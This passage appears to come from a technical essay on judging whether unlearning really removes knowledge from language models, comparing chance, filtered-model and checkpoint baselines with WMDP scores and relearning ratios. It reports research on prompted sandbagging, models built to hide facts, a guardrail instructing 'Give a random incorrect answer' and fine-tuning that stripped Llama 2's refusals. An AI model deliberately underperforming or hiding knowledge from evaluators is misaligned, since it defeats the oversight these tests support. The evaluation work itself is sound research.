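An ignorant model doesn't guess at random. It has habits, such as preferring the letter C. If its choices are unrelated to the correct answers, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of questions on which the model chooses letter i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the share on which letter i is correct. If each of four letters is correct equally often, the sum is 0.25 whatever the model's habits. If C is correct 40% of the time, a model that always chooses C scores 40%. Testers can prevent this by balancing the position of the correct answer.

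The wording must also contain no clues to the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can without seeing the question because it is the only drink.

The facts also have to be independent of everything else the model knows, like the random birth years in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Most real subjects don't meet this condition. A model that has never read about virology may still know enough cell biology to rule out some wrong answers.

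Some questions may not be about the target subject. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) checked 128 questions from WMDP-Cyber, the companion test on cybersecurity, and judged that 20 did not require dangerous knowledge. The original model scored 58% on the test. A treated model that still got 58% of those 20 questions right but guessed on the other 108 would score about 30%. If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%, the same as the paper's own method.

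*SHRED* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between the test questions and the unlearning documents. In WMDP-Cyber, only 46.1% of the correct answers shared a long keyword with those documents. The figure for WMDP-Bio was 92.9%, but many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore lose everything it had learned from the documents and still score well above 25%.

### The clues in WMDP-Bio

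O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. They also gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the test, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left 868. The table shows how the researchers' own models did when those models could see the questions.

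| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(The last column differs slightly from the scores given earlier, which come from a separate table. The strong-filter model's scores on the two parts also imply a total of 39.3%, so one of its figures must be slightly off.)

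Models trained without the subject scored about 15 points above chance on the full test and nine or ten points above it on the remaining 868 questions. The choice of baseline can therefore change the verdict on a treated model. If 25% counts as ignorance, a treated model that scores 34% on the 868 questions would have a gap-closed score of 0.51, and half of the knowledge would seem to remain. If the baseline is instead the average of the two filtered models, the score would be about 1, and almost none would seem to remain.

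Removing the guessable questions did not remove all the clues. The options-only scores imply that the three guessers got between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 questions right. A model that can also see the question has further clues, such as an option that repeats words from the question.

Removing the guessable questions also removed some of the most informative ones. The unfiltered model led the filtered ones by 17 to 24 points on the guessable questions, but by only about 9 on the rest. One reason may be that the three guessers had learned some virology. One of the questions they guessed is about an enzyme that copies the influenza genome, and only one option correctly describes what the enzyme does, so a model that has learned this can pick the right option without seeing the question.

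*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models which reason before answering sometimes work out the missing question from the options and then solve it. *BenchMarker* therefore flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and their guess at the missing question is wrong. This should keep more of the questions that test knowledge.

Clues may also explain some of the apparent recovery after an attack. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP-Cyber questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which an attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is small, but it suggests that the attack may have partly restored a preference for long answers.

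### Options-only controls and cloze tests

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) proposes reporting options-only accuracy as a baseline for multiple-choice tests. A treated model would therefore take the test twice, once with the questions and once with only the answer options. Suppose it scores 38% with the questions and 36% without them, while the original model scores 65% and 45%. Seeing the questions adds 2 points for the treated model and 20 for the original.

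The options-only score measures how well a model can answer from clues in the options, but not whether it uses those clues when it also sees the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions and found no sign that they relied on such clues when they could see the question. Models that don't know the answer may rely on clues more, since they have little else to use.

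The cloze test described earlier prevents the model from comparing options. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. On the rest, the filtered models did no better than guessing, so chance was a good estimate of an ignorant model's score there. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) has since used the same test to evaluate unlearning.

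Cloze scores are low even for knowledgeable models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test but only 46.3% on the cloze test. Clues account for some of that difference, but a model may also know a fact well enough to recognise it in a list without giving it the highest probability in a cloze test. A model can therefore score at chance on a cloze test and still have the knowledge.

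The test format also matters after an attack. Feng and colleagues report that a string of characters designed to bring back forgotten knowledge raised an unlearned model's accuracy to 53.9% when they scored its choice of letter, but accuracy was only 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. They suggest that the string may have improved the model's multiple-choice performance without revealing much knowledge.

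Filtered models might also do badly on multiple-choice tests because the filter removed some of their practice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this with the extra training mentioned earlier, which used about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed their term list. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weak-filter model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. Both gained about two points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

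EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the web page for one of these models, gives scores that support this conclusion. The final stage of pretraining included millions of practice questions and instructions. This stage raised the unfiltered model's score from 38.3% to 43.0%, but the weak-filter model's only from 33.3% to 34.0%. If practice alone had produced the unfiltered model's gain, the weak-filter model should have gained about as much.

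### Scores below the ignorant level

A model with hidden knowledge can look more ignorant than one that never learned the subject, as results on the same page show. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, along with training that disturbs the model's internal activity to make the safeguard harder to bypass. This model scored 27.4% on the 868 questions, while the filtered models scored 34% to 35%. Judged against chance, it seems almost perfectly ignorant and the filtered models do not. But its knowledge returned when the researchers trained it on WikiText, as described earlier.

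If a treated model scores at chance when ignorant models do better, something other than ignorance is affecting its answers. The model may be avoiding answers it can still identify, but the low score doesn't prove this. Circuit breaking alone lowered the strong-filter model's score from 35.4% to 25.0% and the weak-filter model's from 34.0% to 25.5%. Those models had little knowledge to hide, so the method probably stopped them from using clues.

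A model's accuracy can move towards chance without any change to its weights. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes a filter that detects questions on a forbidden subject and adds the instruction "Give a random incorrect answer". The method lowered accuracy on every WMDP subject, and on chemistry it worked about 10% better than RMU.

Scores near chance can also recover after very little training. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio after RMU. Training on five examples from the material it was supposed to keep raised its score to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%.

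### Scores below chance

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains how psychologists use forced-choice tests to detect feigned memory loss. The examiner asks about an event and offers one right and one wrong answer to each question. A person who remembers nothing should get about half of the questions right by guessing. A person who gets far fewer right must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. In laboratory studies, such tests detected 40% to 60% of people who were feigning and cleared about 95% of the others. Almost half of people who feign try to score at chance by mixing right and wrong answers, so a chance score doesn't show that the memory loss is real.

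Some examiners also use a threshold well above chance. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a test in which people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers, but the test is easier than it looks, even for people with memory problems, so examiners suspect feigning when someone gets 45 or fewer right. As with language models, scores should be compared with those of people who have the real condition.

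Whether a score is reliably below chance depends on the number of questions. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, recommend calculating chance performance in hearing tests from the binomial distribution instead of using one fixed percentage. The probability that a guesser gets k or fewer of n questions right is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

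where p is the chance of guessing one question correctly. With four options, a guesser gets 2 or fewer of 20 questions right about 9% of the time, so a score of 10% on such a short test means little. On 400 questions, a guesser would get 72 or fewer right (18%) less than once in a thousand attempts.

Language models can score this low when they know the answers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models questions with ten options, so chance was 10%. When told to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen-2.5-7B got 4 of about 167 economics questions right (2.4%), while guessing would give about 17. Its ordinary score in economics was 54.6%.

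But when Cacioli simply told the models to underperform, none scored below chance in any subject. Llama-3-8B did worse than usual mainly because it kept choosing E and F. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options, and Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1% right when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. A strong preference for certain letters can pull the score towards chance even though the model still has the knowledge, so testers should rotate the options and count how often a treated model chooses each letter.

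A score below chance requires some information about the correct answers, but not necessarily knowledge of the subject. On WMDP-Bio, a model that always avoided the longest option and guessed among the other three would score about 18% without knowing any virology. A below-chance score is better evidence of hidden knowledge when the test has no clues like answer length.

Classifiers that read a model's internal activity can score below chance too. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether a model had memorised a text. After one treatment, the classifiers got most answers wrong, but reversing their answers still separated memorised texts from the others. An auditor who looked only for low accuracy would have concluded that the memory was gone.

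### Checking for general damage

A treated model may also score badly because the treatment damaged it. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes an unlearned model that answered a question about an email address with a row of sixes. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Such damage usually pulls multiple-choice scores towards chance, because the model's choices depend less on the questions. It is unlikely to push scores reliably below chance if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters and the test contains no clues to them.

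Testers can check for damage by asking questions on other subjects in the same format. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking and the extra training scored 42.7% on MMLU, down from 44.9% before treatment, so general damage can't explain its 27.4% on the target subject. Damage can also be limited to one area, so the check should include neighbouring subjects such as cell biology. Testers can also give the model a passage that contains the answer, as O'Brien and colleagues did, to see whether it can still use information about the target subject.

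Another check is to add an answer option for not knowing. *Leak@k* (2025) added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to the WMDP-Bio questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, and the model treated with RMU chose it 62.5% of the time. The model treated with negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less probable, chose it 94.2% of the time. That model often wrote gibberish, so it was probably damaged as well.

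A model that often chooses the extra "I don't know" option could be either avoiding the question or genuinely ignorant. Giving a filtered model the same five options would show how often a model chooses "I don't know" when it has never learned the subject.

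## How a poor baseline mistakes suppression for removal

Even a perfect ignorant baseline leads to the wrong verdict if the tester compares only answers. Lee and colleagues showed this with models they trained from scratch. They trained one language model of about 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half of them English web text and half Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English half only, so it never learned Korean. Then they trained the bilingual model on a mixture of English and Korean text to match the probabilities that the ignorant model gave to each possible next token at every position. By the end, the two models' probabilities hardly differed.

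Next, the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. The copy learned Korean much faster than the model it had copied. They tried ten learning rates, from one thousandth to one millionth, and the copy was ahead at all of them.

Lee and colleagues also started a model from random weights and trained it to copy the ignorant model on the same text. This fresh copy learned Korean at about the same rate as the ignorant model. The bilingual copy most likely learned faster because its weights still held knowledge of Korean. It had also trained more in total than either of the others, but that is an unlikely explanation, because the fresh copy learned no faster than the ignorant model despite having trained on about twice as much text.

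The experiment had the same outcome with arithmetic. These models had about 300 million weights and trained for 1,000 steps, or about 100 million tokens, on English text mixed with equations and word problems. The ignorant model's problems included addition and subtraction but no multiplication or division. After copying the ignorant model, the knowledgeable model relearned multiplication and division quickly in a test of 500 steps and about 2 million tokens. The fresh copy learned them about as slowly as the ignorant model did.

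Copying probably fails to remove knowledge because training changes the weights only as much as it must to change the answers. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues took a model that an unlearning method had stopped from using Korean and deliberately damaged it by shrinking its weights and mixing in random noise. They then trained it to reproduce its old answers until it had regained at least 95% of its performance in English or had gone through the training text once. The heavier the damage, the more slowly the repaired model relearned Korean. A tester looking only at the answers would have had little reason to prefer one of these models to another.

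### Models built to hide facts

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked which tests can detect suppression in models certain to contain the knowledge. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then suppressed 48 of the cities in copies of the models. Kaleem froze the lower layers and applied negative preference optimisation, the unlearning method described earlier, only to the layers above, so whatever the lower layers had stored about those 48 people was still there. The ignorant baselines were models that had learned only the other 60 people's birth cities.

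Kaleem compared the models fact by fact, measuring for each test the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in the suppressed model than in the ignorant one. A probability of 0.5 means that the test does not distinguish the two models. The probability was between 0.51 and 0.58 for answers, including answers to reworded questions, and between 0.65 and 0.80 for relearning. It was highest, between 0.81 and 0.91, for simple classifiers used to predict the city from the model's internal activity.

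The classifiers were less reliable on models that had unlearned in the usual way, with no frozen layers. After negative preference optimisation, they identified the right city for 11% to 17% of the forgotten people in Qwen, compared with 10% in the ignorant model. After RMU, the figure was 10%. By this measure both methods had removed the facts, yet both models relearned them faster than the ignorant model learned them. The evidence is strong for RMU, at 0.82 on the scale above, and weaker for negative preference optimisation, at 0.58 to 0.61. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one ignorant model, so nobody knows how much that figure varies by chance.

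A tester can detect suppression by looking at the probabilities a model gives to answers. The ignorant Qwen model gave the correct city a probability of about one in 90,000 on average (geometric mean), because the sentence could continue in many other ways. The suppressed models gave it less than about one in 10³⁰. Ignorance of where someone was born would not make the true city's probability so low. Every unlearned model in the study gave the forgotten answers much lower probabilities than the ignorant baseline did. Part of the drop came from general damage, because the models also became worse at predicting cities for people they had never been taught about, but the drop was larger for the forgotten people.

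Lee and colleagues' results contain a similar sign of suppression. One unlearning method raised their bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to more than 30. A model that assigned equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have had a loss of about 12.5. Continued training does not directly train a model against the right answers, so it might suppress knowledge without such an obvious sign.

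### Knowledge that returns without being taught

More training on the retained data is enough to restore what some models seemed to have forgotten. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tried to make an image classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, out of 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. The ideal baseline, a classifier trained without those 500 pictures, still labelled just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, brought the original classifier down to about the same accuracy.

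The researchers then trained each classifier for ten more passes through the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100% in several of the unlearned classifiers but stayed just under 50% in the retrained one. The unlearned classifiers could not have learned to recognize those airplanes from the retained pictures, because the retrained classifier would then have improved too.

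The experiment worked only because the airplanes were unusual. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose typical or random airplanes, the retrained classifier recognised nearly all of them from the start, so there was no gap to measure. Further training on new pictures of the same kind restored recognition of the forgotten ones somewhat less than further training on the retained pictures did. This suggests that a tester looking for the effect in a language model should use text from the model's own training data.

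Siddiqui and colleagues also tried training only on the retained pictures, the closest equivalent of continued training, but the classifier did not forget the airplanes. They ran each unlearning method for 100 passes through the data, a third as many as in the original training, at a tenth of the original learning rate. When they added weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, the classifier forgot more and the forgotten knowledge was harder to revive. Forgotten knowledge was generally hardest to revive in the classifiers whose weights had moved furthest from the original. This suggests that short continued training at a low learning rate may not remove knowledge, though a classifier's memory of odd pictures may behave differently from a language model's knowledge of a subject.

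Zheng and colleagues found revival in language models, and their experiments show when a missing baseline matters. In the experiment with invented people described at the start, they did not train a separate model that had never learned about these people. They argued that such a model would have scored close to zero. That is a safe assumption for facts such as exact birthdays, and their model scored 96% after retraining, which is far enough above zero that a rough baseline is good enough.

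Another of Zheng and colleagues' demonstrations is harder to interpret. They took a Llama 2 model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient assistant. Its safety score on a test of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%. They conclude that the original safety training had survived. But refusing is a simple habit, and a model without safety training might also learn it from ten examples. Without such a model as a baseline, newly learned refusals could be mistaken for recovered safety training.

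When a model is tested can also affect the verdict. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, models learning new facts lost old ones and then partly regained them. The collapse was deeper at higher learning rates and lasted longer with more new facts. A model tested at its lowest point could match an ignorant baseline, then rise above it with more of the same training. Palit and colleagues also studied a simplified model of the process. For most old facts in that model, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in the fact's group, even at the lowest point. A multiple-choice question with every option from that group might therefore have revealed knowledge that an open question missed. Testing a treated model at several points, and in more than one format, makes this mistake less likely.

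### Which way each error pushes the verdict

Errors in a comparison don't simply make it less precise. Most of them push the verdict in a predictable direction, as the table shows.

| Source of error | Gap-closed score | Relearning ratio | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline has learned some of the subject | Too high | Too high | Suppression looks like removal |
| The tester compares only answers | May be accurate | Not measured | Suppression looks like removal |
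| The treated model resists relearning | May be accurate | Too high | Suppression looks like removal |
| The baseline is weak in general | Too low | Too low | Removal looks like suppression |
| The tester uses chance on a test with clues | Too low | Not measured | Removal looks incomplete |

Resistance to relearning, which produced the ratio of 20 in *DETER*, can cancel out the advantage of stored knowledge.

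Using the original model as the only reference causes errors in both directions. Kaleem once counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts only if internal activity had moved at least 1.5 times as far from the original for those facts as for unrelated ones. The GPT-2 models that had never learned the facts failed this test, with ratios of 1.02 to 1.26. One of the Qwen models Kaleem had built to hide the facts passed it in its last layer, with a ratio of 1.60.

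A tester can also miss stored knowledge by choosing the wrong text for relearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used 50 steps of gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 model forget the full names of some of TOFU's invented authors. Training it on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, did not bring the names back, even though they appeared in the text. Training it on questions that asked for the full names of different authors brought the forgotten names back within a few steps. The wording of the questions mattered more than the people they were about. A tester who used only the questions about the same authors would have wrongly concluded that the names were gone.

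Yoon and colleagues also reexamined an earlier comparison of relearning texts, which had measured recovery after one pass through each text. Longer texts gave a model more training steps, and recovery sometimes peaked before the end of the pass. When the researchers allowed the same number of steps for every text and recorded the best result at any step, most of the differences between texts disappeared. A comparison between a treated model and its baseline needs the same precautions.

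A relearning ratio is not proof even when the tester has done all this. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that relearning speed can change while a model's outputs and stored information stay the same. They also dispute that missing knowledge alone explains the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues.

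### A model that hides the subject, judged four ways

Suppose a developer has used continued training to remove virology from a model. The figures in this example are invented, except for two published scores on the harder part of WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which stands in for the developer's original model here, scored 43.2%, and their strongly filtered model scored 34.68%.

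The treated model scores 33%, close to the filtered model. But when the developer trains it on virology papers, it reaches a chosen level of performance after only 2 million tokens. It has kept most of the knowledge and hidden it. The developer could judge it against any of these baselines:

- Chance performance is 25%, and there is nothing to retrain.
- The full-size filtered model scores 34.68% and needs 40 million tokens to reach the same level.
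- An earlier checkpoint with some virology in its training text scores 38% and needs 3 million tokens.
- A small filtered model scores 26% and needs 100 million tokens.

The treated model's score has fallen from 43.2 to 33, a drop of 10.2 points. The table shows both measures and the verdict each baseline would lead to.

| Baseline | Gap closed | Relearning ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.2 / 18.2 = 0.56 | None | Nearly half of the knowledge remains |
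| Filtered model | 10.2 / 8.52 = 1.20 | 2 / 40 = 0.05 | Suppressed |
| Leaky checkpoint | 10.2 / 5.2 = 1.96 | 2 / 3 = 0.67 | Mostly removed |
| Small model | 10.2 / 17.2 = 0.59 | 2 / 100 = 0.02 | Suppressed |

The filtered model gives the right verdict, but only because of the relearning test. A developer who looked at the gap-closed score alone would see 1.20 and conclude that nothing was left. (The excess over 1 is not meaningful. With 868 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so 33% and 34.68% are effectively the same.)

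The leaky checkpoint makes the treated model look as if it has lost the knowledge on both measures. The checkpoint scores 5 points higher than the treated model, and the treated model no longer relearns much faster, because the checkpoint also starts with useful knowledge. The developer could easily attribute the remaining difference of a million tokens to chance.

The small model leads to the right verdict here, but it would have led to the same verdict for almost any large treated model, as the next case shows.

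### A model that has lost the subject

Now suppose that continued training has removed the knowledge. This treated model scores 34%, a fall of 9.2 points, and needs 38 million tokens to reach the chosen level, almost as many as the filtered model.

| Baseline | Gap closed | Relearning ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.2 / 18.2 = 0.51 | None | About half of the knowledge remains |
| Filtered model | 9.2 / 8.52 = 1.08 | 38 / 40 = 0.95 | Removed |
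| Leaky checkpoint | 9.2 / 5.2 = 1.77 | 38 / 3 = 12.7 | Removed, with strong resistance to relearning |
| Small model | 9.2 / 17.2 = 0.53 | 38 / 100 = 0.38 | Suppressed |

When chance is the baseline, the two treated models look almost the same, and removal looks half finished in both. Whatever the baseline, the gap-closed score is slightly higher for the model that hides its knowledge of the subject than for the one that has lost it, so a developer who ranked treatments by this score would choose the wrong one.

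Using the small model as the baseline now leads to the wrong conclusion because that model learns slowly. The leaky checkpoint leads to the correct conclusion about removal, but its ratio of 12.7 suggests resistance or damage that doesn't exist.

The developer can correct for the small model's weakness with a control subject, as described earlier. Suppose the small model needs 50 million tokens to learn the control subject and both treated models need 20 million, a ratio of 0.4. Dividing the virology ratios by 0.4 gives 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05 for the model whose virology knowledge is suppressed and 0.38 / 0.4 = 0.95 for the model that has lost it. These are the same ratios as with the full-size filtered model. A real correction would be less exact because a small model's disadvantage can vary from subject to subject.

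No control subject can correct the misleading figures from the leaky checkpoint, because that checkpoint learns unrelated material at a normal speed and the control ratio would be close to 1. A developer should therefore worry more about leakage than about weakness, which other tests can detect.

The two flawed baselines are still useful together. The leaky checkpoint makes the ratio too high and the small model makes it too low, so the ratio against a good baseline should lie between the two results. For the model that hides virology, the range is 0.02 to 0.67. The developer can conclude that knowledge remains, provided that 0.67 is too far below 1 to be due to chance. For the model that has lost virology, the range is 0.38 to 12.7, which includes 1, so the developer can't tell whether knowledge remains. This reasoning fails if the checkpoint is also a slow learner or if the small model's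 filter has leaked.

### Choosing baselines on a limited budget

A tester can start with comparisons that need no pretraining and pay for better baselines only if the cheap ones leave the question open.

1. **Rehearse on models with known histories.** Apply the planned continued training to a public model that has an ignorant twin, such as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model or one of the perturbed *Hubble* models. If the treatment only suppresses knowledge there, it has little claim to trust elsewhere. Also build a model that is certain to hide facts, as Kaleem did by freezing the lower layers, and confirm that the tests detect it.

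2. **Compare answers with an ignorant model's answers.** Use a cloze test as well as multiple choice, and record the probability of the right answer. The scores of a public filtered model are a better guide than chance, provided that the models are similar in general ability. If the treated model clearly knows more than an ignorant model would, the knowledge is still there and no relearning test is needed. If it matches the ignorant model or does worse, continue.

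3. **Prepare the relearning test before choosing more baselines.** Include text on the subject and questions in the same wording as the final test, but keep the tested facts out of both. Give every model the same number of steps and the same choice of learning rates, and measure performance throughout. Add a control subject that none of the models has learned.

4. **Use two cheap baselines with opposite flaws.** An early checkpoint costs nothing if the developer has kept it, and it will usually contain some of the subject. A small filtered model is cheap enough to train with several seeds, and it will be weak in general. The level that the models have to reach must be low enough for the small one.

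5. **Read each ratio with the baseline's flaw in mind.** Leakage pushes the ratio up, so a ratio well below 1 against the checkpoint is strong evidence of suppression, while a ratio near 1 means little. General weakness pushes it down. An uncorrected ratio near 1 against the small model therefore favours removal, if the treated model learns the control subject at a normal speed and shows no sign of resisting the target subject.

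6. **Pay for a closer match if the results conflict.** A branched checkpoint is the cheaper choice, and the tester can stop there if the treated model relearns clearly faster. Otherwise, only a full-size filtered model can settle whether knowledge from before the branch is gone.
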